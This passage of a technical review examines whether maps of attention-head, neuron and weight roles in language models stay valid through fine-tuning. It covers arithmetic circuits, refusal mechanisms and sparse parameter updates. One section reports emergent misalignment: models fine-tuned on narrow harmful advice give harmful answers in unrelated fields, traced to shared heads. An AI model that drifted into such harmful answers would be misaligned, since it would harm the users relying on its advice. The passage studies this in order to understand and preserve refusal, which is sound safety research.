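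In Llama-7B, all 40 fetching heads carried the object, while five of the seven transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors carried the position. The five structure readers passed none of the tests, so the description of their role is based only on where they attend. The same swaps had the same kinds of effect in all three fine-tuned models, where the fetching heads performed their function better, by up to 20% in Goat. This is good evidence that the groups kept their functions, but the descriptions of those functions are incomplete. In follow-up tests with varied prompt wording, swapping the transmitters' output gave the predicted answer at most 38% of the time.

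The researchers also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads alone brought Llama-7B up to the level of Goat and FLoat, so the base model's later layers could still use the fine-tuned heads' outputs. This doesn't show that training improved the original 40 heads, because a head's output also depends on the layers below it, and because the researchers copied from a longer list of heads, found in the fine-tuned models.

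### From 72 heads to 175

That longer list came from repeating the whole search in Goat and FLoat, where each new circuit had 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added components with the same functions as the old ones. If so, this is recruitment, and a map made before fine-tuning would have missed most of the final circuit.

Some of the growth may come from the search method. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, and the researchers kept the top 90 in Llama but the top 200 in the fine-tuned models. Pruning then removed 20% of the 90 and 12.5% of the 200, so most of the extra heads did contribute. But the researchers didn't test how many heads would survive pruning in Llama if they started from 200.

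When the researchers ran the 175 heads of Goat's circuit in the original Llama-7B and replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the whole model. Many of the extra heads, which the first map had left out, could therefore probably already help with the puzzle before any arithmetic training, while some heads outside Goat's circuit lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning may mostly have strengthened the extra heads.

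The new circuits contain most of the old one, but not all of it. Goat's and FLoat's lists of heads are more than twice as long as the original, yet each has only 54 of the 72 original heads in the same group. Goat's list of fetching heads lacks 13 of the original 40, and five of those 13 appear among its position transmitters. These five may have changed roles, or they may always have done both, with training changing only where they rank.

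Goat and FLoat were trained on the same data, but their published lists share only 40 of 68 fetching heads. Some of the difference between either model and Llama must therefore come from the training method or from noise in the search, rather than from the arithmetic.

### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

Fine-tuning is less likely to change a circuit if the model already does the task well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, therefore chose tasks with more room for improvement, such as adding and subtracting, continuing a number sequence and finding a least common multiple. LoRA training raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on these tasks from 10–47% to 70–99%.

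They used EAP-IG to extract a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it, keeping the highest-scoring 5% of edges each time. On most tasks these edges reproduced over 80% of the model's performance, even before training. This is possible because a circuit only has to reproduce the model's outputs, including its wrong answers.

To measure change, they counted the nodes or edges that differed between each checkpoint and the next. If $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$ are these ten counts and $N$ is the number of nodes or edges in the first circuit, then

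$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{10}}{10N}$$

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and both rates fell as training went on. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning, with two other parameter-efficient methods, and in two larger models. The largest model, OPT-6.7B, changed most. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by changing the connections between components that stay in place.

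### How a cut-off can create turnover

Keeping only the top 5% of edges makes small changes in their scores look large. Suppose the scores at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9 and, on some scale, follow a bell curve. Only about 64% of the edges in the top 5% at the first checkpoint will remain there at the second. The other 36% will have fallen below the cutoff, many only slightly, and other edges will have replaced them. An edge that drops out and later returns counts as two changes.

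Nodes are much less sensitive to this, because a head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If each edge has an independent 36% chance of dropping out, a head with three edges in the circuit leaves 5% of the time, and a head with two leaves 13% of the time. With two edges per head, edges turn over 2.8 times as fast as heads, which is within the range Wang and colleagues measured. Noise alone could therefore produce the ratio of edge changes to node changes, so the ratio is not evidence of rewiring.

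Turnover fell over the ten checkpoints, whereas constant noise alone would have kept it level. So some of the early change was probably real, although smaller weight updates late in training would also produce a decline.

A second experiment also suggests that the edge changes are not just noise. Wang and colleagues found the five layers where the most edges had changed and gave those layers higher-rank LoRA updates in a new run. On number sequences, accuracy averaged 92.2%, against 81.7% when five random layers got the higher rank. But on many tasks the changes clustered in the middle of the network, and the experiment didn't test whether simply choosing middle layers would work as well. The method also needs one finished fine-tuning run to find its layers, so it uses drift rather than assuming there is none.

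The paper includes something close to a noise floor. The researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the test examples, extracted the circuit again from the same model, and measured how many edges overlapped. The overlap was higher in the pretrained and fine-tuned models than in one with random weights. They used this to argue that the circuits were real, but didn't subtract the mismatch between extractions from the turnover.

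Once the cut-off is taken into account, the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Prakash and colleagues compared heads, and most of the components in the arithmetic circuits stayed too. Both studies also found new components after training. They still disagree about how much a circuit changes. Starting skill is a plausible explanation, but low starting skill coincided with direct training on the task, which could also explain the difference. The training data of Goat and FLoat didn't include the box puzzles, while Wang and colleagues trained each model on the task they then mapped.

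The addition tasks in Wang and colleagues' study could help separate the effect of starting skill from that of training directly on the task. Pythia-1.4B trained directly on both versions, starting at 46.9% accuracy with numbers up to 100 and 9.9% with numbers up to 500. If starting skill matters, turnover should be greater in the harder version, but Wang and colleagues don't relate turnover to starting accuracy.

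### Heads that come and go in reasoning training

Alignment and reasoning training share some methods. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared two of them by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems separately with SFT and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against one another. Every 100 steps, they extracted a circuit on problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, and looked for heads that were not in the base model's circuit.

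SFT added many heads to the circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. About half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end of training. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The final set was small and overlapped little with the heads that SFT added.

Park and colleagues also examined a model that DeepSeek had distilled by training it on a stronger model's written reasoning. Its circuit retained about two-thirds of the heads and all of the feed-forward blocks from the base model's circuit, and included many new heads.

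The methods differed less in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where GRPO also activated many heads in the early and middle layers after checkpoint 500 and so looked more like SFT.

The count of new heads is hard to interpret because the researchers used different prompts for the two models. For the base model, the clean prompt began an answer in the base model's style, and the corrupted prompt began one in the reasoning model's style. For the trained model, they swapped the two. A head that reacts to the phrasing of written reasoning could therefore look new even if it reacted the same way before training. This matters less for the difference between SFT and GRPO. Small fluctuations around a cut-off could also make heads appear and disappear, but then SFT's heads should have done the same, and most of them didn't.

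There is less evidence that the new heads do the reasoning. The table gives scores for two distilled models after Park and colleagues set different groups of heads to zero. The AIME has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The AMC is an easier competition.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
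| New heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered the AIME score by one problem, and it lowered the AMC score less than removing the heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit. In the larger model, removing the new heads raised the AIME score by four problems. Removing about ten of the heads that SFT added to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B brought scores close to zero, but so did removing the trivia heads from the distilled 1.5B model, which suggests that such a collapse is weak evidence about reasoning.

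*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021), an older study of BERT, defined a head's role by where its attention goes: to nearby words, to grammatically related words, to words in the same sentence, or to special markers such as the one between sentences. After fine-tuning on four language tasks, the average scores for these roles shifted in the last four of BERT's 12 layers and hardly at all in the others. Each average covers every head in a group of four layers, so two heads in the same group could trade roles without changing it. Attention patterns are also a weak guide to causal importance, as Li, Sen and colleagues found for whole layers.

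### Base models already refuse

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so alignment doesn't have to teach refusal almost from nothing, as fine-tuning did with the arithmetic tasks. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were selective. The count included only answers that began with stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it probably missed some refusals. Yu and colleagues' figures for other base models are similar or lower.

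Alignment falls between the box puzzles and most of the arithmetic tasks in how skilled the model is before fine-tuning. But it trains refusal directly, as Wang and colleagues did with arithmetic.

A base model could also refuse by a different mechanism from its chat version. To test this, the researchers took the refusal direction from each chat model and applied it to the corresponding base model. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the direction made the base model refuse far more often, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism those two models already had.

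LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but often by saying that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. Vicuna, its chat version, stopped refusing when its own direction was removed, but not when the base model's direction was removed.

The difference may come from the pretraining data. LLaMA 1 was trained on text from before ChatGPT's release, while the other two models came later and their training data may have included many ChatGPT refusals. A base model trained on thousands of chatbot refusals has already had something close to alignment training, so alignment has less left to change. A test reported in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too* found that Pythia-12B, whose training data is public and older, refused 13% of harmful requests. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than Gemma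 2 9B, which could explain its odd refusals even if ChatGPT text played no part.

Prakash and colleagues found the most persistence in this same pair, LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna. The 72 box-tracking heads recovered 97% of Vicuna's accuracy, but the base model's refusal direction did not carry over. The same kind of chat training apparently changed the mechanism behind refusal, which it trained, but not the one behind box tracking, which did not need to change. This is not a controlled comparison, because one result concerns heads and the other a direction, and the two studies may have used different releases of Vicuna. Still, it is a reason not to infer from the box-tracking heads that refusal heads persist too.

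### Refusal after three kinds of training

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the heads and blocks that produce refusal in the nine trained models whose refusal directions they had compared. Both forms of SFT, with and without written explanations, used the same 20,000 prompts, four-fifths of which were harmless. ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset.

In each trained model, they used patching to shortlist layers and heads, then measured each shortlisted component's exact effect on refusal. The effect is positive if the component promotes refusal and negative if it suppresses it.

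| | Ordinary SFT | SFT with explanations | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | Feed-forward block 31 dominates (+0.90) | Spread over feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | All components promote refusal, with similar strength | Feed-forward blocks 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) stand out | All components promote refusal, with similar strength |
| Qwen3-8B | Top feed-forward blocks promote refusal | Feed-forward block 31 suppresses it (−0.36) | Feed-forward block 32 promotes it (+0.48) |

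Nguyen and colleagues did not map refusal circuits in the base models, so we can't tell from the experiment how far each method moved a circuit. But the three methods in each row start from the same base model, so if they produce three different maps, the base model's map can match at most one of them.

One component, head 25 in Llama, did keep its role across methods. It suppressed refusal in all three trained models, with an effect of −0.33 after ordinary SFT, −0.20 after SFT with explanations and −0.15 after ORPO. Attack success on one set of harmful prompts fell in the same order, from 34.3% to 6.7% to 1.2%. The head may matter less as safety improves, but three training runs can't establish that link. Head 25 was also a poor place to intervene, because steering it towards refusal in the SFT model made the model repeat single tokens or the question itself.

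The amount of noise in the table varies by model. Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts and checked how stable the ranking of components was. In Gemma, the correlation between rankings was 0.93 for SFT with explanations but only 0.45 for ordinary SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. We would expect such low correlations if many components have nearly equal effects, since tiny differences then decide their order. A list of Gemma's "top refusal heads" after ordinary SFT would be close to arbitrary, and it would change between prompt samples even if the model stayed the same. In Qwen, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90, so its differences are more trustworthy.

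Resampling prompts doesn't capture all the variation. Two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint, on the same hardware and software, differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, which the model refused in one run and answered in the other. The researchers trained each combination of model and method only once, so they can't separate the effect of the method from the variation between training runs.

### Shared heads in misaligned models

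Fine-tuning can also make an aligned model less aligned. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful advice in one narrow field starts to give harmful answers in unrelated ones. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and asked whether the resulting models used the same heads.

The researchers copied the fine-tuned output of each of 368 heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the model's activations towards a "misaligned" direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If each top five were chosen at random, all three would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries. However, heads close to the layer where the researchers measured the direction may have had an advantage in the ranking.

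They then restored the original outputs of each model's own top five heads while it generated answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Original outputs for the top five heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Original outputs for random heads in the same layers | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

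Restoring the five heads cut misaligned answers by about three-quarters in the financial and sports models, but by less than half in the medical model. Given the comparison with random heads, an arbitrary intervention of this size would probably not have the same effect.

The researchers also copied the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. The medical model's heads reproduced 59% of the effect of the financial model's own heads. The sports model's heads reproduced 119% of the effect in the medical model. These figures are averages over at most nine prompts, and all three models came from one starting model with one random seed.

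The result suggests that similar training from the same starting point affects similar parts of the network. If this holds for alignment, an engineer could learn from one trial run where refusal will end up, even if the base model's map is wrong. But Haseeb and Tahir didn't test what the three heads did before the harmful training. Copying a head's output also copies the effects of every earlier layer, so the heads may be doing the same thing as before on different inputs. A role map would then be right about these heads but miss the components that training had changed.

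## Subnetworks: whether training changes the same parameters each time

Haseeb and Tahir compared training runs by their attention heads. Researchers can also compare individual weights, subtracting one checkpoint from another to find which weights training changed. These form a subnetwork. If every training run changed the same small subnetwork, an engineer might be able to predict which parts of a role map could become inaccurate after training.

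Interest in subnetworks goes back to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. The hypothesis is that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. Researchers find the ticket by pruning weights, then train the remaining ones, often from their original starting values. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues worked on a related idea, skill localisation, which means finding the small set of parameters that holds what a language model learned from fine-tuning on a task.

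### How much of the network changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. Seven reinforcement learning and preference training methods, including DPO, ORPO and GRPO, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 86.0% of its weights did not change.

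Alignment usually starts with SFT, which changes most of the weights. A map of component roles made from the base model has to remain accurate after that change, while a map made after SFT only has to remain accurate through later training, which changes far fewer weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. Learning from text that the model might have written itself requires only small weight changes, whatever the loss function. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. However, some of these comparisons used public checkpoints, so the runs may also have differed in learning rate.

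A similar proportion of the weights changed in nearly every layer and weight matrix, except the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Because each component contains many weights, even a sparse change can affect every component on a role map. A feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights: a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and a column of $W_{\text{down}}$, each with 4,096 entries. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B. If those changes were spread evenly, about 2,300 weights would change in every neuron.

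The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. A rank-16 LoRA update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix reaches at most 0.4%. The two kinds of training therefore change a network very differently, even if both changes are limited.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but let only the subnetwork's weights change. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The retrained models did slightly better than the models trained with all weights free to change. For DPO, the average score on five reasoning tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3, and for PRIME, the score on a maths benchmark was 72.2, compared with 69.8.

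The retrained weights were also close to those of the fully trained model. Counting the frozen weights, which match automatically because full training had barely moved them, 94.0% of weights in the DPO model and 90.5% in the PRIME model matched to within $10^{-5}$. If the subnetworks were as large as those in the released DPO and PRIME models, only about 68% and 59% of the trainable weights matched.

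With a looser tolerance of $10^{-4}$, every weight matched. This test is weak because the learning rate peaked at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. The starting model might have matched too, even before this training.

The experiment shows that the other weights didn't need to change for this training to succeed, but not that this subnetwork was the only one that would have worked. The researchers also had to finish one training run to know which weights to train in the next, so the list of changed weights cannot serve as a role map made in advance.

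### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds to see whether training changes the same weights each time. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights.

1. If the two runs picked weights independently, 36.7% of the first run's 367 would also change in the second, which is about 135.
2. The measured share was 60.5%, or about 222 weights.
3. The other 145 weights that changed in the first run did not change in the second.

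The Jaccard overlap is 222 / (367 + 367 − 222), or 0.43, compared with the 0.22 expected by chance. Although the two runs differ only in their seed, about two-fifths of the weights that each run changes are not changed in the other.

The researchers also compared runs on different data, and a DPO run with a PRIME run that differed in seed, data and algorithm.

| What differed | Weights changed in A and B | Share of A's changes also in B (chance) | Share of B's changes also in A (chance) |
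|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The rows are hard to compare directly because the subnetworks differ in size. The overlap is largest when the smaller subnetwork lies entirely inside the larger one. The overlap was 38% of the way from chance to that maximum when only the seed differed, 48% when the data differed and 47% when all three did. Changing the task apparently did not reduce the overlap, though each row is a single comparison and the last row used a different starting model.

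The overlap seems to reflect something about the starting model that makes some weights easier to change, whatever the training is for. If the weights that change were the ones that carry the trained behaviour, training on a new task should change different weights.

### Rounding and the 10⁻⁵ tolerance

One candidate is the size of the weights, because of how computers store them. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this ignores large relative changes in small weights, such as a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' paper shows how much the tolerance matters.

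| Model | Training | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B (from SFT) | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

KTO and SimPO are preference methods, and PPO is an older form of reinforcement learning. The stricter tolerance hardly affects the results for some models, but for others it counts about a quarter more of the network as changed. The ORPO model in the last row falls well below the paper's headline range even with the looser tolerance.

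Rounding hides further changes. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. During training, the optimiser usually updates a more precise 32-bit copy, then rounds it to 16 bits to run the model. Near 0.02, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.000122 apart, so a weight starting at one of them has to move about 0.000061 before its rounded value changes. If each step moves the weight by 0.000001, which is typical of reinforcement learning, that takes about 61 steps in the same direction. The rounded value of a weight of 0.0002 changes at the first step, because 16-bit values near it are much closer together, but the $10^{-5}$ tolerance would hide that change until about the tenth step.

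Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight updates in five models during GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the 16-bit values did not change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training entirely in 32 bits. The sparsity vanished, and performance was identical. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues got a similar result by raising the learning rate, which made more of the updates too large to be lost to rounding. In a later paper, *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee and others also attribute the sparsity to very small updates combined with rounding.

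So most of the "unchanged" weights did change, but by too little to be counted. Updates from reinforcement learning still look much sparser than those from SFT when the stored values are compared exactly. In the recount by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 36% to 92% of weights kept the same 16-bit value after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Miahi and Belilovsky found that the learning rate affects sparsity most. It is typically lower in reinforcement learning, which could explain much of the gap.

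Rounding affects training as well as measurement. In many reinforcement learning setups, the 16-bit copy generates the answers used for training. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), only 0.4% to 0.5% of that copy's weights changed per step in Qwen3-1.7B, so its answers reflected the optimiser's state from 50 to 150 steps earlier. An engineer who measures roles on the 16-bit copy during training would also be measuring an outdated version of the model.

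### Is there still a preferred location?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that it doesn't explain which weights change. They compared five models that different developers had trained from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and reinforcement learning methods. In the query matrix of one middle layer, the changed weights had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns. When the researchers did their own training run, the stripes appeared early and stayed in place.

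The chance figures in both papers assume that every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes that false. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that visible changes fell on small weights more often than chance would predict. If the smaller half of a model's weights each had a 66% chance of changing in any run, and the larger half each had a 7% chance, each run would change about 37% of all weights, and two independent runs would share about 60% of their changes. Those are almost exactly the figures that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for two seeds. The 66% and 7% are invented, so this example doesn't show that weight size explains the whole overlap. But ruling that out would require a baseline that draws random weights of matching sizes.

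### What changed weights reveal about roles

Even a perfect list of changed weights would not reliably show which roles changed. As in the door-code assistant, a neuron can lose its role while its own weights stay fixed, or keep its role while they change.

An experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues shows that weights and functions are only loosely connected. Before training Qwen3-4B-Base, they rewrote the weights of two layers without changing what the layers compute. In one layer, they rotated the value vectors inside each attention head and adjusted the output matrix to undo the rotation. In the other, they also shuffled the order of the heads. They then compared the weights that changed during training with those that changed in a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two rewritten layers but stayed high in all the others.

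They take this as evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights steers the updates. The rotated layer is more informative about role persistence, because every head stayed in place and did the same job as before, yet a comparison of changed weights would have shown nothing in common between the two runs. The experiment does not show whether the same heads changed in both runs, which a role map would need to predict.

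How much the weights change is not much more informative than where they change. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting between runs, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, measured on the new task, which explained 96%. On language models, it explained 71%. Forgetting is a loss of ability rather than a change of role, but an engineer who protects a component presumably wants to prevent it.

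### Choosing weights before training

A method that picks weights before training comes closer to a role map. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, rank each weight $\theta_i$ by its Fisher information,

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where the model itself writes the answers $y$. The score is high if a small change in the weight alters the probabilities of those answers a lot. They prove that the average gradient $g_i$ satisfies $|g_i| \le s\sqrt{F_i}$, where $s$ measures the strength of the training signal. In reinforcement learning, $s$ depends on how much the rewards vary. In SFT, it grows as the training examples become less like the model's own writing, so the limit on each gradient loosens. This fits the denser updates from unfamiliar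 data.

They tested the ranking by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning. When only the top 5% of weights could change, the model achieved 98.8% of the improvement from full training, and with only the top 0.1% it achieved 85.2%. Randomly selected weights did clearly worse at every size tested.

The ranking also stayed fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues recomputed it during full training and checked how many of the original top 1% still ranked that high.

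| Training step | Original top 1% still in the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 250 | 76.7% |
| 500 | 74.4% |
| 750 | 73.7% |
| 1,000 | 73.2% |

The fall in the first 250 steps may be mostly noise. Each ranking came from 800 prompts with one answer each, and the researchers didn't rank the starting model twice to see how much the results vary by chance. If two rankings of the same model would agree on only about 77% of the top weights, the table shows a drift of 3 or 4 percentage points over the whole run. If they would agree on nearly all of them, training replaced about a quarter of the list, mostly early on.

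This is encouraging for methods that choose in advance which weights to train, but a high Fisher score shows only that a weight affects the model's answers to maths problems, not what role it plays in producing them. The experiment also used only one small model and one task, with no alignment training.

### Random weights often work too

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained randomly chosen weights instead of ranking them first. They drew 20 random selections, each containing 1% of the weights, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and trained each selection with reinforcement learning on mathematics or on sorting names. Nearly all the selections matched or beat full training, although any two shared almost no weights (a Jaccard overlap of 0.005, as expected by chance). Performance fell sharply when 0.01% of the weights or fewer were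 trained.

They explain this by how little the training needs to change the model. They analyzed the gradients and found about 44 important directions of change in a model with 490 million weights. Adjusting a random 1% of the weights, almost five million, can move the model in all of those directions.

This seems to contradict the finding that random selections do worse than high-Fisher ones. The learning rate is one likely reason for the difference. When Adewuyi and colleagues trained 1% of the weights, they raised it a hundredfold so that each weight could change more, and they tuned it separately for each size of selection. Training also collapsed more often than when they trained all the weights. Random weights may be able to produce the same result but be harder to train.

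In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for supervised fine-tuning on ordinary language and vision tasks. Their "slice" is a block of neighbouring rows or columns in a weight matrix. They argue that any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained network can reduce the loss when trained alone, and that training a few slices across the layers can match full fine-tuning. Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, by contrast, researchers have to search for a special subnetwork.

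The argument is that slices of the same matrix have similar strength, and that a pretrained network already represents most of what a new task needs along a few directions, so almost any slice can influence those directions. In RoBERTa, the variation in strength between slices was only 0.001 to 0.003 on the paper's measure. The proof that several slices can match full training also assumes that the weights move only a little, so that the network responds to the changes almost linearly. In practice, a slice one row or column wide was often enough. The standard version of the method moves to a new slice every 500 steps, but Kowsher and colleagues also report good accuracy with a fixed slice.

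Each row of $W_{\text{up}}$ holds the input weights of one neuron, so training a random slice of that matrix is much like training random neurons. Suppose an engineer trains only neurons 3 and 7 of the door-code assistant, and refusals improve. Training neurons 2 and 9 might have improved them just as much, so this result doesn't confirm the role map. To support the map, the engineer would also have to train an equal number of random neurons, with a learning rate tuned for them, and get a worse result. Even then, training neurons 3 and 7 might have worked better only because the model's output is more sensitive to them. Comparing them with other neurons that have similar Fisher scores would help separate sensitivity from a role in refusal.

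None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, and refusal may depend on fewer components than arithmetic does. But if refusal has the same redundancy, engineers could strengthen it by training neurons that weren't previously involved in it. Freezing the neurons that were involved may not preserve refusal, because almost any other part of the network could learn to comply with requests the model should refuse.

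## Critical periods and how quickly roles change

If even randomly chosen weights can often learn a task, a trained network must stay fairly flexible, but research on critical periods suggests a limit to this flexibility. A critical period is a stretch of training in which a temporary fault in the data does damage that later training does not repair. Networks may therefore fix the roles of their layers early in training. If so, a pretrained model would begin alignment with its roles largely fixed, and a map of those roles would stay accurate. But the critical-period experiments trained small networks from scratch, mostly on images, so their results need checking against measurements of how fast language models change during fine-tuning.

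### Training on blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, borrowed the idea of a critical period from biology, where kittens that have one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in it. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For the first epochs (passes through the data), they blurred each 32-by-32 image by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained for 160 more epochs on clean images, so every network had the same amount of clean training however long the blur had lasted.

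Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the damage was permanent, and the final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on clean images. To find out when networks were most sensitive, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blur introduced later did little or no harm.

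Networks first trained on upside-down images, or on images with swapped class labels, recovered quickly once the researchers corrected the images or labels. Random noise in place of images did lasting damage, but less than blur did, because networks learn nothing about real images from noise but learn from blur that images have no fine detail.

The falling learning rate may contribute to critical periods, but they also appeared when the rate was constant, and lasted longer. In the runs where it fell, it dropped by 3% every epoch, to 16% of its starting value by epoch 60, which would make late repairs slow. Critical periods also appeared with two other architectures and a different optimiser.

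### Fisher information and the division of work between layers

To see what the blur had changed inside the network, the researchers measured Fisher information. The score that Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng used to rank single weights is one diagonal entry of the full Fisher matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)^\top\right]$$

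where $x$ is an input from the dataset and the label $y$ is drawn from the network's own output distribution $p_w$. If training moves the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the output distribution shifts by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$. Moving a weight with a Fisher score of 4 by 0.1 therefore shifts the output by 0.02, while the same move in a weight with a score of 0.04 shifts it by only 0.0002. The full matrix is too large to compute, so Achille and colleagues used its trace, which adds up the scores of all the weights in a layer or in the whole network.

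The trace rose steeply at the start of training, then fell once accuracy began to improve more slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network first builds strong connections and then discards redundant ones, after which it can no longer redistribute work among its layers. The match between the two curves suggests a link, but both could peak early in training without one causing the other.

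Networks trained on clean images relied most on their middle layers, and blur shifted the strongest connections to the top layers. Some of that strength moved back to the middle if the blur ended early, but if it ended at epoch 100, the strength of each layer's connections stayed almost constant and the middle layers remained underdeveloped. So a late change in the data left the division of work between layers in place, even though a different division would have given better accuracy.

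### Why roles might stop changing

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) reproduced critical periods in networks simple enough to describe with exact equations. One of these networks has two separate pathways whose outputs are added together. Each pathway is a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions in between.

Suppose two pathways must supply a total strength of 10 for a feature of the data. Any split, such as 5 + 5 or 10 + 0, gives the same loss. Each pathway's contribution grows at a rate that depends on its current size and on the remaining error, which is 10 minus the total. A pathway with a head start therefore extends its lead, especially in deeper networks. Once the total reaches 10, the error is zero and both pathways stop growing, whatever the split.

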